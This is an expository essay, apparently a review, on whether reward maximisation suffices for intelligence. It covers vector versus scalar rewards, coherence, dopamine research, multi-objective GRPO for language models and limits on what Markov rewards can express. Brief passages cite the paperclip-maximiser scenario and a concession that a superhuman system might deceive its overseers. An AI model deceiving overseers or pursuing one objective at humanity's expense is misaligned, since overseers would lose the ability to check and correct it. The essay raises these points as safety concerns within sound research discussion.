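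This is a serious objection to the safety of such a robot but a weaker objection to the hypothesis, because a robot that could defeat a whole household would need a good deal of intelligence. But the example does weaken the claim that particular abilities "must" arise. In an empty kitchen, nobody makes a mess and there are no conversations to follow, so the robot would have no further use for language. A reward requires an ability only if there is no easier way to get the reward without it. Anyone predicting which abilities will arise therefore has to consider all the shortcuts too.

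Glukhov makes a similar point about evolution. If reproductive success is the reward, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, and they have no brains. Silver and colleagues can reply that plants don't need brains to live as they do. This reply is reasonable, but it means that most of the explanation lies in the environment. To explain why squirrels have memories and oaks don't, we need to know what each has to do to survive, not only that both maximise reward.

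Glukhov's economic examples concern people whose choices seem to leave them worse off. The typical innovator can expect to gain little or even lose by innovating, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Many criminals would earn more over their lives from lawful work. People also keep to commitments, such as marriages and friendships, when they would gain by breaking them. Glukhov takes these as evidence against a single reward. They are good evidence against the idea that people maximise income, but Silver and his co-authors never said that a person's reward is money. A defender could add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but that would be fitting the reward to whatever people do, as with the rat and the free food.

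Glukhov also argues that one couldn't add up the advantages and disadvantages in common units. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the related argument that an agent needs several rewards. For evolution, the objection about units seems too strong. A web-building spider has poor eyesight and a fine sense of vibration. Better eyes would use more energy and might help it catch more prey, and both affect how many young it leaves.

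In the 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues answer the charge of behaviourism in one line, saying that reinforcement learning allows an agent to construct and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists didn't deny that organisms have internal states. They explained an organism's behaviour by its genes and its history of stimuli and rewards. He has a point about the form of the explanation, because Silver and colleagues also derive an agent's abilities from its reward and environment, and say explicitly that they don't go into the nature of the agent.

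Sutton would accept that description but not the criticism. In the AIhub interview he drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs it. Sutton thinks AI researchers have argued too much about algorithms and neglected what the system is trying to compute. On this reading, reward explains why a squirrel would want a memory, but not how the memory works. Sutton has spent his career on the second kind of explanation, which a behaviourist would consider unnecessary, and he thinks it is necessary but separate from the first.

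### Reward as a result and reward as a drive

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that reward is "not quite enough". Doina Precup also co-wrote the 2021 paper. She and her two co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, wrote the 2026 paper for a conference in Montréal that August. Anna Harutyunyan had earlier worked with Abel and colleagues on *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which recommended a more nuanced approach to the reward hypothesis.

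Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish whether a behaviour ends up increasing reward from whether increasing reward is what drives it. The phrase "subserving the maximisation of reward" does not separate the two. A cook who clears the worktop before starting will probably cook better, but it doesn't follow that the cook clears it by estimating how much better the meal will be.

They take the workspace example from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who in 1995 distinguished planning in time (finding a good sequence of actions) from the intelligent use of space (arranging things so that the right action becomes easier to find). Kirsh and Paul Maglio had noticed something similar in the video game Tetris. Even expert players rotate falling pieces more than they need to, apparently because it is easier to turn a piece on the screen than in the head.

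The notebook comes from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook is always available, it does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude from this that an agent can deal with missing information either by improving its internal memory or by acting on the world.

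This matters when the state isn't Markov. If the agent's state contained everything relevant, Otto wouldn't need a notebook. When it doesn't, an agent trained with the usual reinforcement learning methods can have trouble learning to write things down. Suppose Otto's trip gives a reward of 10 if he wrote down the address the day before and 0 if he didn't, and writing it down gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if he writes it down and 0 if he doesn't.

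Suppose a learning agent in Otto's place observes the same thing on the morning of the trip whether or not it has written down the address, because the notebook is shut. If it has written the address half the time, its estimate of that morning's value will be about 5. Temporal-difference learning then gives −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 for writing and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for not writing, so the agent wrongly learns to stop writing.

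Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude from difficulties like this that maximising reward isn't enough to learn intelligent behaviour in a world without Markov states. As support, they mention that deep reinforcement learning systems nearly always have extra training goals to help them form useful representations.

The example supports a narrower conclusion, that learning from reward can be difficult in practice. A learner whose only aim was reward would still get the right values of 8 and 0 if it waited to see how each whole trip turned out and credited the result to the previous day's choice. Such learning becomes slow and noisy when many other things happen between the choice and the result, but Silver and colleagues had declined to give any guarantee about learning from reward. They also allowed for an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it, which could include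 a liking for tidy worktops.

Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a separate principle, coherence, instead of treating tidiness as one more reward. They describe it as a drive towards a "resonant coupling" between agent and environment. When Otto reads the address or a Tetris player gets a piece the right way round, something confusing becomes clear and the agent can act. They draw on Maturana and Varela's idea that an organism and its surroundings shape each other over time. They distinguish coherence from minimising surprise, which an agent could achieve by staying in a dark room. An agent seeking coherence has to encounter confusion, because it gains by resolving it.

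To express this mathematically, they replace ordinary numbers with complex ones. Many reinforcement learners calculate the value of an action by multiplying features, which describe the situation, by weights, which the agent has learned. A complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase. If the feature φ and the weight w are both complex, then

w\*φ = |w||φ|[cos(θ) + i sin(θ)]

where w\* is w with the sign of its angle reversed, |w| and |φ| are the two sizes, θ is the difference between the two phases, and i is the square root of −1. With sizes of 2 and 3, the result depends on the phase difference as follows:

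| Phase difference | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

The real part is the value the agent tries to increase. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the imaginary part as a measure of how confused the agent is. When the feature and weight are in phase, the confusion disappears and the value is highest. An agent could therefore raise its value by getting reward or by bringing itself and its surroundings into phase, for instance by making a note.

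They also suggest that the agent needs no further history when the imaginary part is zero, which would make the Markov property a special case of coherence. The last row of the table is a problem for this, because at 180° the imaginary part is also zero, but feature and weight are as far out of phase as they can be. If agents seek coherence because it raises the real part of their value, it is also not obvious how this differs from maximising one more quantity. Harutyunyan and colleagues answer that the increase comes from how the agent and its environment fit together, not from reward, but they have yet to show that an agent built this way would behave differently.

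The paper offers a conceptual sketch, with no algorithm or experiment, and leaves the technical development for later. The conference abstract by Harutyunyan and colleagues proposes a complex-valued reward function, while the paper starts from complex-valued features and weights. The Bellman equation would need changing, and because complex numbers have no natural order, "choose the action with the highest value" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare them. A task like Otto's would be a fair first test. An agent seeking coherence should learn to write the address down sooner than one that waits for the result of each trip or one that gets a bonus for taking notes.

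## The case for several rewards instead of one, from 2021

Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors accept that maximising reward may produce intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. Their reply to Silver and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They argue that animals weigh several drives against each other, that an agent with a separate reward for each objective adapts faster when priorities change, and that building a general intelligence to maximise a single number is dangerous.

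Vamplew and colleagues agree with "Reward is enough" that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some uses of language. They doubt that it could produce subtler uses, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. But a single reward could cover that case if losing trust reduced the speaker's later reward. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well one number can represent a trade-off.

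### Trade-offs that no weighting finds

A vector reward is a list with one number for each objective. Adding up each objective's rewards over time gives a list of returns, which a utility function turns into one score for the overall result. Turning several numbers into one is called scalarisation, and the simplest way to do it is to multiply each number by a weight and add the products.

Suppose a relief lorry serves two villages, A and B, and its reward lists the crates delivered to each. It can take 10 crates to A or 10 to B. If it visits both, the extra fuel leaves room for only 4 crates for each.

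| Policy | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights favouring A (0.7, 0.3) | Smaller of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A: (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Split: (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All to B: (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose one policy earns 10 of reward A and none of B, another earns 10 of B and none of A, and a third, the split, earns 4 of each. The split never ranks highest under a weighted sum of the two rewards. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so one of the first two policies always scores at least 5. But if the utility is the smaller of the two totals, the split ranks highest, with a score of 4 against 0 for each of the others.

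A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. All three of the lorry's policies are on it. But on a graph, the split policy lies below the straight line between the other two, so maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives never selects it. This matters because Silver and colleagues had answered the worry about multiple objectives by saying that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations" of them.

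Now suppose the driver tosses a coin and takes everything to A or everything to B. On average each village gets 5 crates, so the utility of the expected return is 5, which beats the split. But on any single trip one village gets nothing, so the utility of every trip is 0, and so is the expected utility. Tossing the coin is better if the lorry goes out every day and the villages can store food, because then the average matters, while the split is better for a single emergency delivery.

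The coin toss also weakens the objection to weighted sums. If only averages matter, (5, 5) beats (4, 4), so the split is no longer on the Pareto front. Weighted sums miss something important here only if we care about what happens on each trip.

### What one number can still express

A defender of scalar reward doesn't have to use a weighted sum. Once someone has settled on a utility function, the designer can calculate it at the end of each trip and give the agent the result as a single reward. The lorry's agent would then get 0, 4 and 0 for the three policies, and would learn to split the crates.

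In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that several rewards can be combined into one number given at the end of a task, but they describe two drawbacks. Learning is slow because the agent gets no reward until the end. If chance affects the results, the best next action also depends on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, so the state has to include the running totals. They ask why an agent that already has those totals should learn only from the final number.

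Rewards can also be given before the end. Under the rule that Bowling and colleagues use, the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the score. If the lorry delivers 4 crates to A first, each earns 0 because B still has none. The next 4 crates, delivered to B, earn 1 each. This gives the correct total of 4, but a crate delivered to B earns 1 or 0 depending on what A has already received. The reward is therefore Markov only if the state records the deliveries so far.

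One kind of goal can't be handled this way. Suppose the aim is to maximise the utility of the expected return, so that the coin toss is better than either extreme. Whatever reward the designer assigns to each trip, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for the two extremes, so it can't be higher than both. No scalar reward can therefore make an agent strictly prefer the coin toss to both extremes, even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Whether a reasonable goal can have this form depends on which consistency conditions we expect preferences to meet.

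Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, where no gain on a second objective makes up for any loss on the first. If an agent can cause only whole numbers of injuries and save at most 100 minutes, a reward of 1 point per minute saved and a penalty of 101 points per injury puts safety first. But if both quantities can vary continuously, no single numerical reward can reproduce this ordering.

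After Vamplew's group gave a talk on the subject in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He has a point, because an agent with several rewards still has to choose one action. The agents that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recommend also combine their rewards into a single score, but they do so internally, after learning about each objective separately. For most goals, then, the dispute is about where and when to combine the rewards, which affects how an agent learns more than what it can be asked to do.

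### When priorities change

The case for combining rewards late is strongest when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose single reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer must change the reward and the car must learn a new policy.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and 4 litres of fuel, and a back road takes 30 minutes and 2 litres. If the car loses 1 point per minute and 3 per litre, it loses 32 points on the motorway and 36 on the back road, so it takes the motorway. If the fuel penalty then rises to 6 points per litre, it loses 44 on the motorway and 42 on the back road, so the back road becomes the better choice. A car that has kept time and fuel separate can work this out at once, but one that has learned only the totals of 32 and 36 can't, because it has no record of how much of each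 total came from fuel.

Multi-policy learning goes further by finding the best policies for many possible utility functions in advance. The preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough* describes a cycle in which the system computes a set of policies, selects and carries out the one that fits the current utility function, and an overseer then reviews the result. If the overseer dislikes the trade-off, the system can switch to another policy without retraining.

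All this takes more computation, and the amount rises with the number of objectives. An agent can also adapt without a vector reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that an agent with a model of its world can keep the model when the reward changes, although it still needs experience of the new reward before it can act well. Slow adaptation doesn't refute "Reward is enough", which made no claim about how quickly agents learn, but it would give someone building a car good reason to keep the rewards separate.

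### Whether several rewards are safer

The pebble collector in "Reward is enough" reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make paperclips. They conclude that even if a scalar reward is enough for general intelligence, it isn't enough for a general intelligence that serves human interests.

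A designer could subtract points for harm from a single reward, and a vector reward offers no protection against a harm that nobody thought to list. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum post, one commenter asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of "breaking your reward signal into several channels". The reply was that a suitable single reward is very hard to specify, that the agent may be unable to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent can't learn about values it isn't currently rewarded for. Another point in the reply was that designers could treat several ethical frameworks as separate objectives and have the agent look for a compromise where the frameworks conflict.

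The first of these points has some experimental support. In their work on agents that avoid side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found that on some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one.

Separate rewards may also make an agent easier to supervise. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks these objectives separately could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down. It could also explain afterwards how much of one objective it had given up for another, whereas a single-objective system could report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

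The people in charge have these advantages only as long as they can check the system. The preprint concedes that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. Somebody also has to choose the utility function, and the wrong one could be as dangerous as the wrong reward.

Another commenter thought "Reward is enough" had a more basic problem than the number of rewards. The commenter wrote that the paper's supporting arguments would work just as well if "reward" were replaced with "physics" throughout. The commenter liked the multi-objective approach but wanted to move further away from reward maximisation, and complained that Silver and his co-authors showed little interest in how real reward signals are built.

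### Several drives in one animal

Vamplew and colleagues expected that if they were right about vector rewards, animals would have them. Evolution may have a single objective, reproductive success, but animals pursue food, water, sex and company without needing any idea of reproductive success. Even the need for salt involves several signals, from taste, the gut and the concentration of the blood. The brain's ventromedial prefrontal cortex may put such needs on a common scale, but their relative weights change as the animal gets hungrier or thirstier.

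A changing exchange rate doesn't rule out a single reward. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, gives a single reward that changes with hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share one signal because pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. But a single reward could reflect this difference by penalizing each moment of pain far more than each moment of mild hunger.

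Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argued more specifically that different parts of one brain need different training signals. When a young bird is learning to sing, the part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides how to spend the morning should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice. No single signal can train both parts. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would get little reward for practising even though it should continue.

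He also imagined a brain in which every part learns to avoid bad experiences. A camper with such a brain wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. He might learn to camp somewhere else, but he might also learn not to open his eyes, or not to recognise spiders. To stay accurate, perception has to be trained on what is there, whether or not it is pleasant.

Byrnes thought that Silver and colleagues had not clearly distinguished evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution counts as the maximiser, it is trivially true that maximising reward can produce language, since humans exist. He thought the claim was mostly false if it meant that one reward signal trains a whole brain. He allowed that they might call a system with many training signals a more sophisticated reinforcement learner, but said he did not get that impression from their paper.

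### Whether dopamine carries one signal

Since the 1990s, the standard theory has been that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got or now expects. Temporal-difference learning uses the same quantity. If all dopamine neurons broadcast the same error, the brain would closely resemble a learner with a scalar reward.

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes proposed three kinds of dopamine signal and compared them to marking an exam with one overall grade, a grade for each section, or the correct answer to each question. To support the second kind, he cited research on songbirds in which fewer than 15% of the neurons in one dopamine region connected to the brain's song system, but those were the ones that signalled errors in the song. Vamplew and colleagues relied on this account for part of their case.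 In January 2023 Byrnes added a note saying that the article had "important errors", though he still thought much of the general picture was right.

Newer evidence bears on the question more directly. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed that animals learn a separate value for each type of reward and combine them according to current need:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

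Here V₁(x) is the value of situation x counting only the first type of reward, such as food, and m₁ is how much the animal currently needs it. If the needs never change, this gives the same values as ordinary temporal-difference learning, but the two differ when needs change. In an earlier experiment, rats learned that one lever went with sugar and another with unpleasantly salty water. When researchers then put them into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they went straight to the salt lever. The formula predicts this at once if m for salt goes from −1 to +2, whereas an ordinary temporal-difference learner would first have to taste the salt again.

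To test the idea, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey expecting either juice or banana. The responses of 7 neurons depended on both the type of reward and how much the monkey valued it. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors, so the data didn't fit a brain with separate sets of neurons for food and drink. The researchers stress that 19 neurons from one animal provide only preliminary support.

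A larger study in mice points towards a more widely shared signal. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained mice to recognise one tone for food and another for water. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 recorded neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% of 69 did. The response was stronger to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked. Artificially activating hunger neurons in well-fed mice strengthened the response to the food tone but did not change the response to the water tone. This signal looks like a single reward adjusted for need, although the brain must track food and water separately somewhere upstream to adjust it.

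Other dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. The signal accompanied movement and shrank as the mouse's choice became more predictable. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with a new one, but it didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Triggering dopamine there made mice more likely to repeat the same action after the same sound. In the researchers' simulations, this signal was not enough for learning a task on its own, but it helped to consolidate what had been learned from reward.

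In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. This may help explain latent learning, as when Tolman's rats learned a maze without food. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026), Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues found that dopamine mostly reflected reward prediction error in the striatum, but stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

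So dopamine carries several signals, which supports Byrnes. This is weaker support for vector reward, because signals can differ even when there is only one reward. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* discusses a theory that dopamine neurons calculate different errors because each receives different information about the situation, which could also happen in an agent with one reward.

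### Several rewards for a language model

Developers of language models face the same choice between one reward and several, since they want answers that are correct, clear, safe and not too long. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The method scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, divides by the spread of the scores, and makes answers that scored above the average more likely. The simplest way to handle several objectives is to add their rewards into one score before this calculation.

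Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues at Nvidia showed in *GDPO* (2026) that adding rewards together before adjusting them discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one case, the first answer earns nothing and the second earns only the format point, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the second answer earns both points, so the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so training favours the answer with only the right format as strongly as the one that is also correct. If the method adjusts each reward separately before adding them, the better answer gets +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting rewards separately worked better than ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

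In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Yuki Ichihara and colleagues reported that when one reward varies much more than the others, it dominates the total, and the model may improve on that objective at the expense of the rest. Scaling each reward by its own variation reduced the problem. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Yining Lu and colleagues instead changed the rewards' weights during training. On mathematics problems, this produced better trade-offs than fixed weights, and in fewer training steps.

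Keeping the scores separate for longer doesn't always help. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions using a checklist for each question. They either marked each item separately and took a weighted sum, or gave the whole checklist to another language model for one overall score. The overall score worked better. A judge that sees all the items together can give a low score to an answer with one fatal error, while a fixed weighted sum may not.

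In all of these methods, the rewards are still combined into one number that determines how strongly training favours an answer. The gains from handling them separately are therefore evidence about how to train a model efficiently, and they leave open whether a single, better-designed reward could have expressed the same goal. Liu and colleagues used such a reward when one objective was much easier than another. Changing the weights often didn't make the model put correctness first, so they gave the reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct.

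## Tasks that no Markov reward can express, from 2021

Vamplew and colleagues drew on animals, engineering and safety to argue for several rewards. Abel and colleagues asked a narrower question that can be answered mathematically, which is whether a single Markov reward can express every task a designer might want done. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both Abel's paper and "Reward is enough" in 2021.

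Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise any reward she gives him. Alice may know everything about the environment, but Bob learns about it only by acting in it. She chooses a task, then looks for a Markov reward that conveys it. The environment has finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is fixed, and each policy always takes the same action in a given state.

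Alice could define a task as a single best policy. A suitable reward then always exists, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. She can give a point for each action that the policy would take and nothing for any other. But this definition doesn't rank the remaining policies. In a grid with a goal and a fire, staying at the start is better than walking into the fire, yet both simply count as failures to reach the goal. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer kinds of task:

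- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if the good policies tie for the highest value from the starting state and every bad policy has a lower value.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks policies, for example as great, good and bad, and may leave some unranked. The values have to follow her ranking.
- An ordering of trajectories. A trajectory is a record of Bob's states and actions over a set number of steps. Alice ranks these records, and the returns have to follow her ranking.

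The main theorem of "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is that, for each kind of task the paper considers, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express.

### A lamp and two buttons

Picture a lamp that starts red and then alternates between green and red, whatever Bob does. Bob has two buttons, and the task is to press the same one at both colours. Either button will do. If the state is the colour of the lamp, Bob has four policies, which we can label by the button he presses at red followed by the button he presses at green: 11, 12, 21 and 22. Alice accepts 11 and 22. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image, where Bob has to press different buttons, but the proof is the same.)

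A Markov reward here consists of four numbers: r₁ and r₂ for pressing button 1 or 2 at red, and g₁ and g₂ for pressing them at green. Red appears at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the discounted number of reds is A = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). Each green comes one step after a red, so the discounted number of greens is B = γA. The values of the four policies are

V₁₁ = Ar₁ + Bg₁

V₁₂ = Ar₁ + Bg₂

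V₂₁ = Ar₂ + Bg₁

V₂₂ = Ar₂ + Bg₂

If we add them in pairs, V₁₁ + V₂₂ and V₁₂ + V₂₁ both come to A(r₁ + r₂) + B(g₁ + g₂). So for every Markov reward,

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

If both acceptable policies had higher values than the other two, then V₁₁ > V₁₂ and V₂₂ > V₂₁, so the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal, so no such reward exists. This holds for every discount factor, and would still hold if Alice allowed 11 and 22 to have different values.

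The same example proves the theorem for orderings. Dividing policies into good and bad is already a simple ordering, and the argument works for two-step trajectories with A = 1 and B = γ.

A Markov reward scores what Bob does at red and at green separately, but Alice cares about the combination. Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot that should go all the way round a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that.

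Alice could still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding only button 1, since Bob would learn policy 11. But this reward gives the lowest value to policy 22, which does the task just as well. That matters if Bob never finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate note that finding it is often impossible in complex environments, so a reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### Adding memory to the state

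The standard reply is that the state contained too little information. Suppose Alice adds the previous button to the state and gives Bob a point whenever he presses the same button again. This reward is Markov in the new state. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Acceptable? | 1 point for button 1 | 1 point for repeating the last button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| 12 | No | 5.26 | 0 |
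| 21 | No | 4.74 | 0 |
| 22 | Yes | 0 | 9 |

When only button 1 earns reward, the rewards of the acceptable policies total 10, and so do those of the other two, as the proof requires. When repetition is rewarded, the totals are 18 and 0. Now that Bob has a memory, he could also switch buttons occasionally, but he would lose a point each time, so he does best to stick to one button.

This is a good reply to the lamp example, but a larger state makes learning harder. The lamp had two states before the change and now has five: one for the first step, and one for each combination of colour and previous button. If the task depended on every button Bob had pressed, there would be more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and he would be unlikely to learn from any of them twice. Abel and colleagues gave this growth as a reason to study Markov rewards. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences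 in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same problem for planning, but identifies cases where a much smaller summary of the past may be enough.

Someone also has to know what Bob needs to remember, and Bob has to be able to see that information. If Alice recorded the last button without showing him the record, pressing the same button at the same colour would sometimes earn a point and sometimes not, and nothing visible in his current state would explain why.

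Engineers often provide the memory with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress and gives out the rewards. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. Its position on the grid doesn't show whether it has been to the coffee machine, but an automaton can switch from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee" when the agent gets there. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that ordinary learning algorithms then work again because the reward is Markov once the state includes this memory. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) similarly proves that an agent using its monitors needs no further memory to act optimally if it sees the enlarged state.

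An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't count without limit. For instance, it can't check that an agent has delivered exactly as many parcels as it collected when there is no upper bound on the number of parcels. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) handles such tasks with a richer monitoring language.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether one could express everything the other could. They argue that none of the 17 is both easy to optimise and expressive enough to cover most of the others.

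They also found tasks that no reward machine can express. With a reward machine, a tiny change in the policy can make only a tiny change in its value. But if the task is to press a button eventually, with no deadline, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it at each step will succeed with probability 1, while an agent that never presses it will fail, although their policies are almost identical.

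### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. It first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, for example, policy 11 presses button 1 at red 5.26 times and at green 4.74 times. A policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its reward, so requiring 11 to have a higher value than 12 gives a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. A standard method called linear programming then finds the largest margin by which every good policy can have a higher value than the others. If that margin is zero, as with the lamp, no Markov reward expresses the task.

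Comparing every policy would take too long, since with 20 states and 3 actions there are 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion. The algorithm therefore compares the good policies only with the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. In this example, each good policy has at most 40 fringe policies to compare it with.

Checking the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. If every good policy beats every fringe policy, these improvements can't lead out of the good set, so the optimal policy must be good. Improvements that start from a bad policy must then cross the fringe to reach the optimum, so that policy is no better than some fringe policy and worse than every good one. Checking only the fringe lets the algorithm run in polynomial time.

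The algorithm is fast only if rewards can take any value. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. She also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the actions have opposite effects, so the action that keeps Bob in place in one moves him in the other. Each environment has a reward that expresses the same set of acceptable policies, but no reward based only on the state works in both. If Alice can already list the good policies, she could also just give one to Bob. The algorithm is therefore more useful for studying what rewards can express than for training agents.

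Abel and colleagues tested whether Markov rewards could express randomly chosen tasks in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 tasks, each a random set of acceptable policies, usually two. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the sets got larger and as the policies in a set became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies could differ in value as long as they all beat the others. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples, but it doesn't measure how often designers would face them, because few people would want a random pair of policies.

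In another experiment, an agent moved around a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, and had a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Alice accepted two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Abel and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times, with 250 attempts in each run. Agents with a reward from the algorithm soon learned one of the two policies. Agents with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned behavior that matched Alice's policies slightly less closely on average. Abel and colleagues don't consider either result better, because the two rewards express different goals.

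### Several rewards with minimum levels

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asked when several Markov rewards can together express a set of acceptable policies. Each reward has a minimum expected return, and a policy is acceptable if it reaches all of these minimums.

We can solve the lamp task this way with two rewards, X and Y. Let X be +1 for pressing button 2 at red and −1 for pressing it at green, let Y be X with the signs reversed, and set both minimums at −2. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

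| Policy | Return from X | Return from Y | Reaches both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 12 | −4.74 | 4.74 | No |
| 21 | 5.26 | −5.26 | No |
| 22 | 0.53 | −0.53 | Yes |

This works because each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The lamp's four policies are the corners of a rectangle, with 11 and 22 at opposite corners. One reward with a minimum gives a single straight boundary, which can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Two rewards give two boundaries, and the good policies can lie in the strip between them.

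Miura's theorem generalizes this. The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. One reward with a minimum is enough exactly when the convex hulls of the good and bad policies don't overlap. Several rewards are enough exactly when no bad policy lies in the convex hull of the good ones. Alice never needs more rewards than there are bad policies. Policies that never choose at random are always corners, so several rewards can express any set of them, as long as Alice doesn't try to separate two policies that behave identically.

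This gives vector reward a provable advantage, but only among policies that don't choose at random. If Bob tosses a coin at every step to pick a button, his expected returns are 0.26 from X and −0.26 from Y. He meets both minimums even though he presses different buttons on successive steps half the time. His point is midway between 11 and 22, so no choice of rewards and minimums could exclude him without also excluding 11 or 22.

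### Avoiding risk and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate found similar limits for goals that people often have, unlike the artificial goal of pressing the same button twice. They proved that when there are several objectives, one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking is equivalent to ordering them by a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes goals such as maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety, except in special cases where one objective makes no difference.

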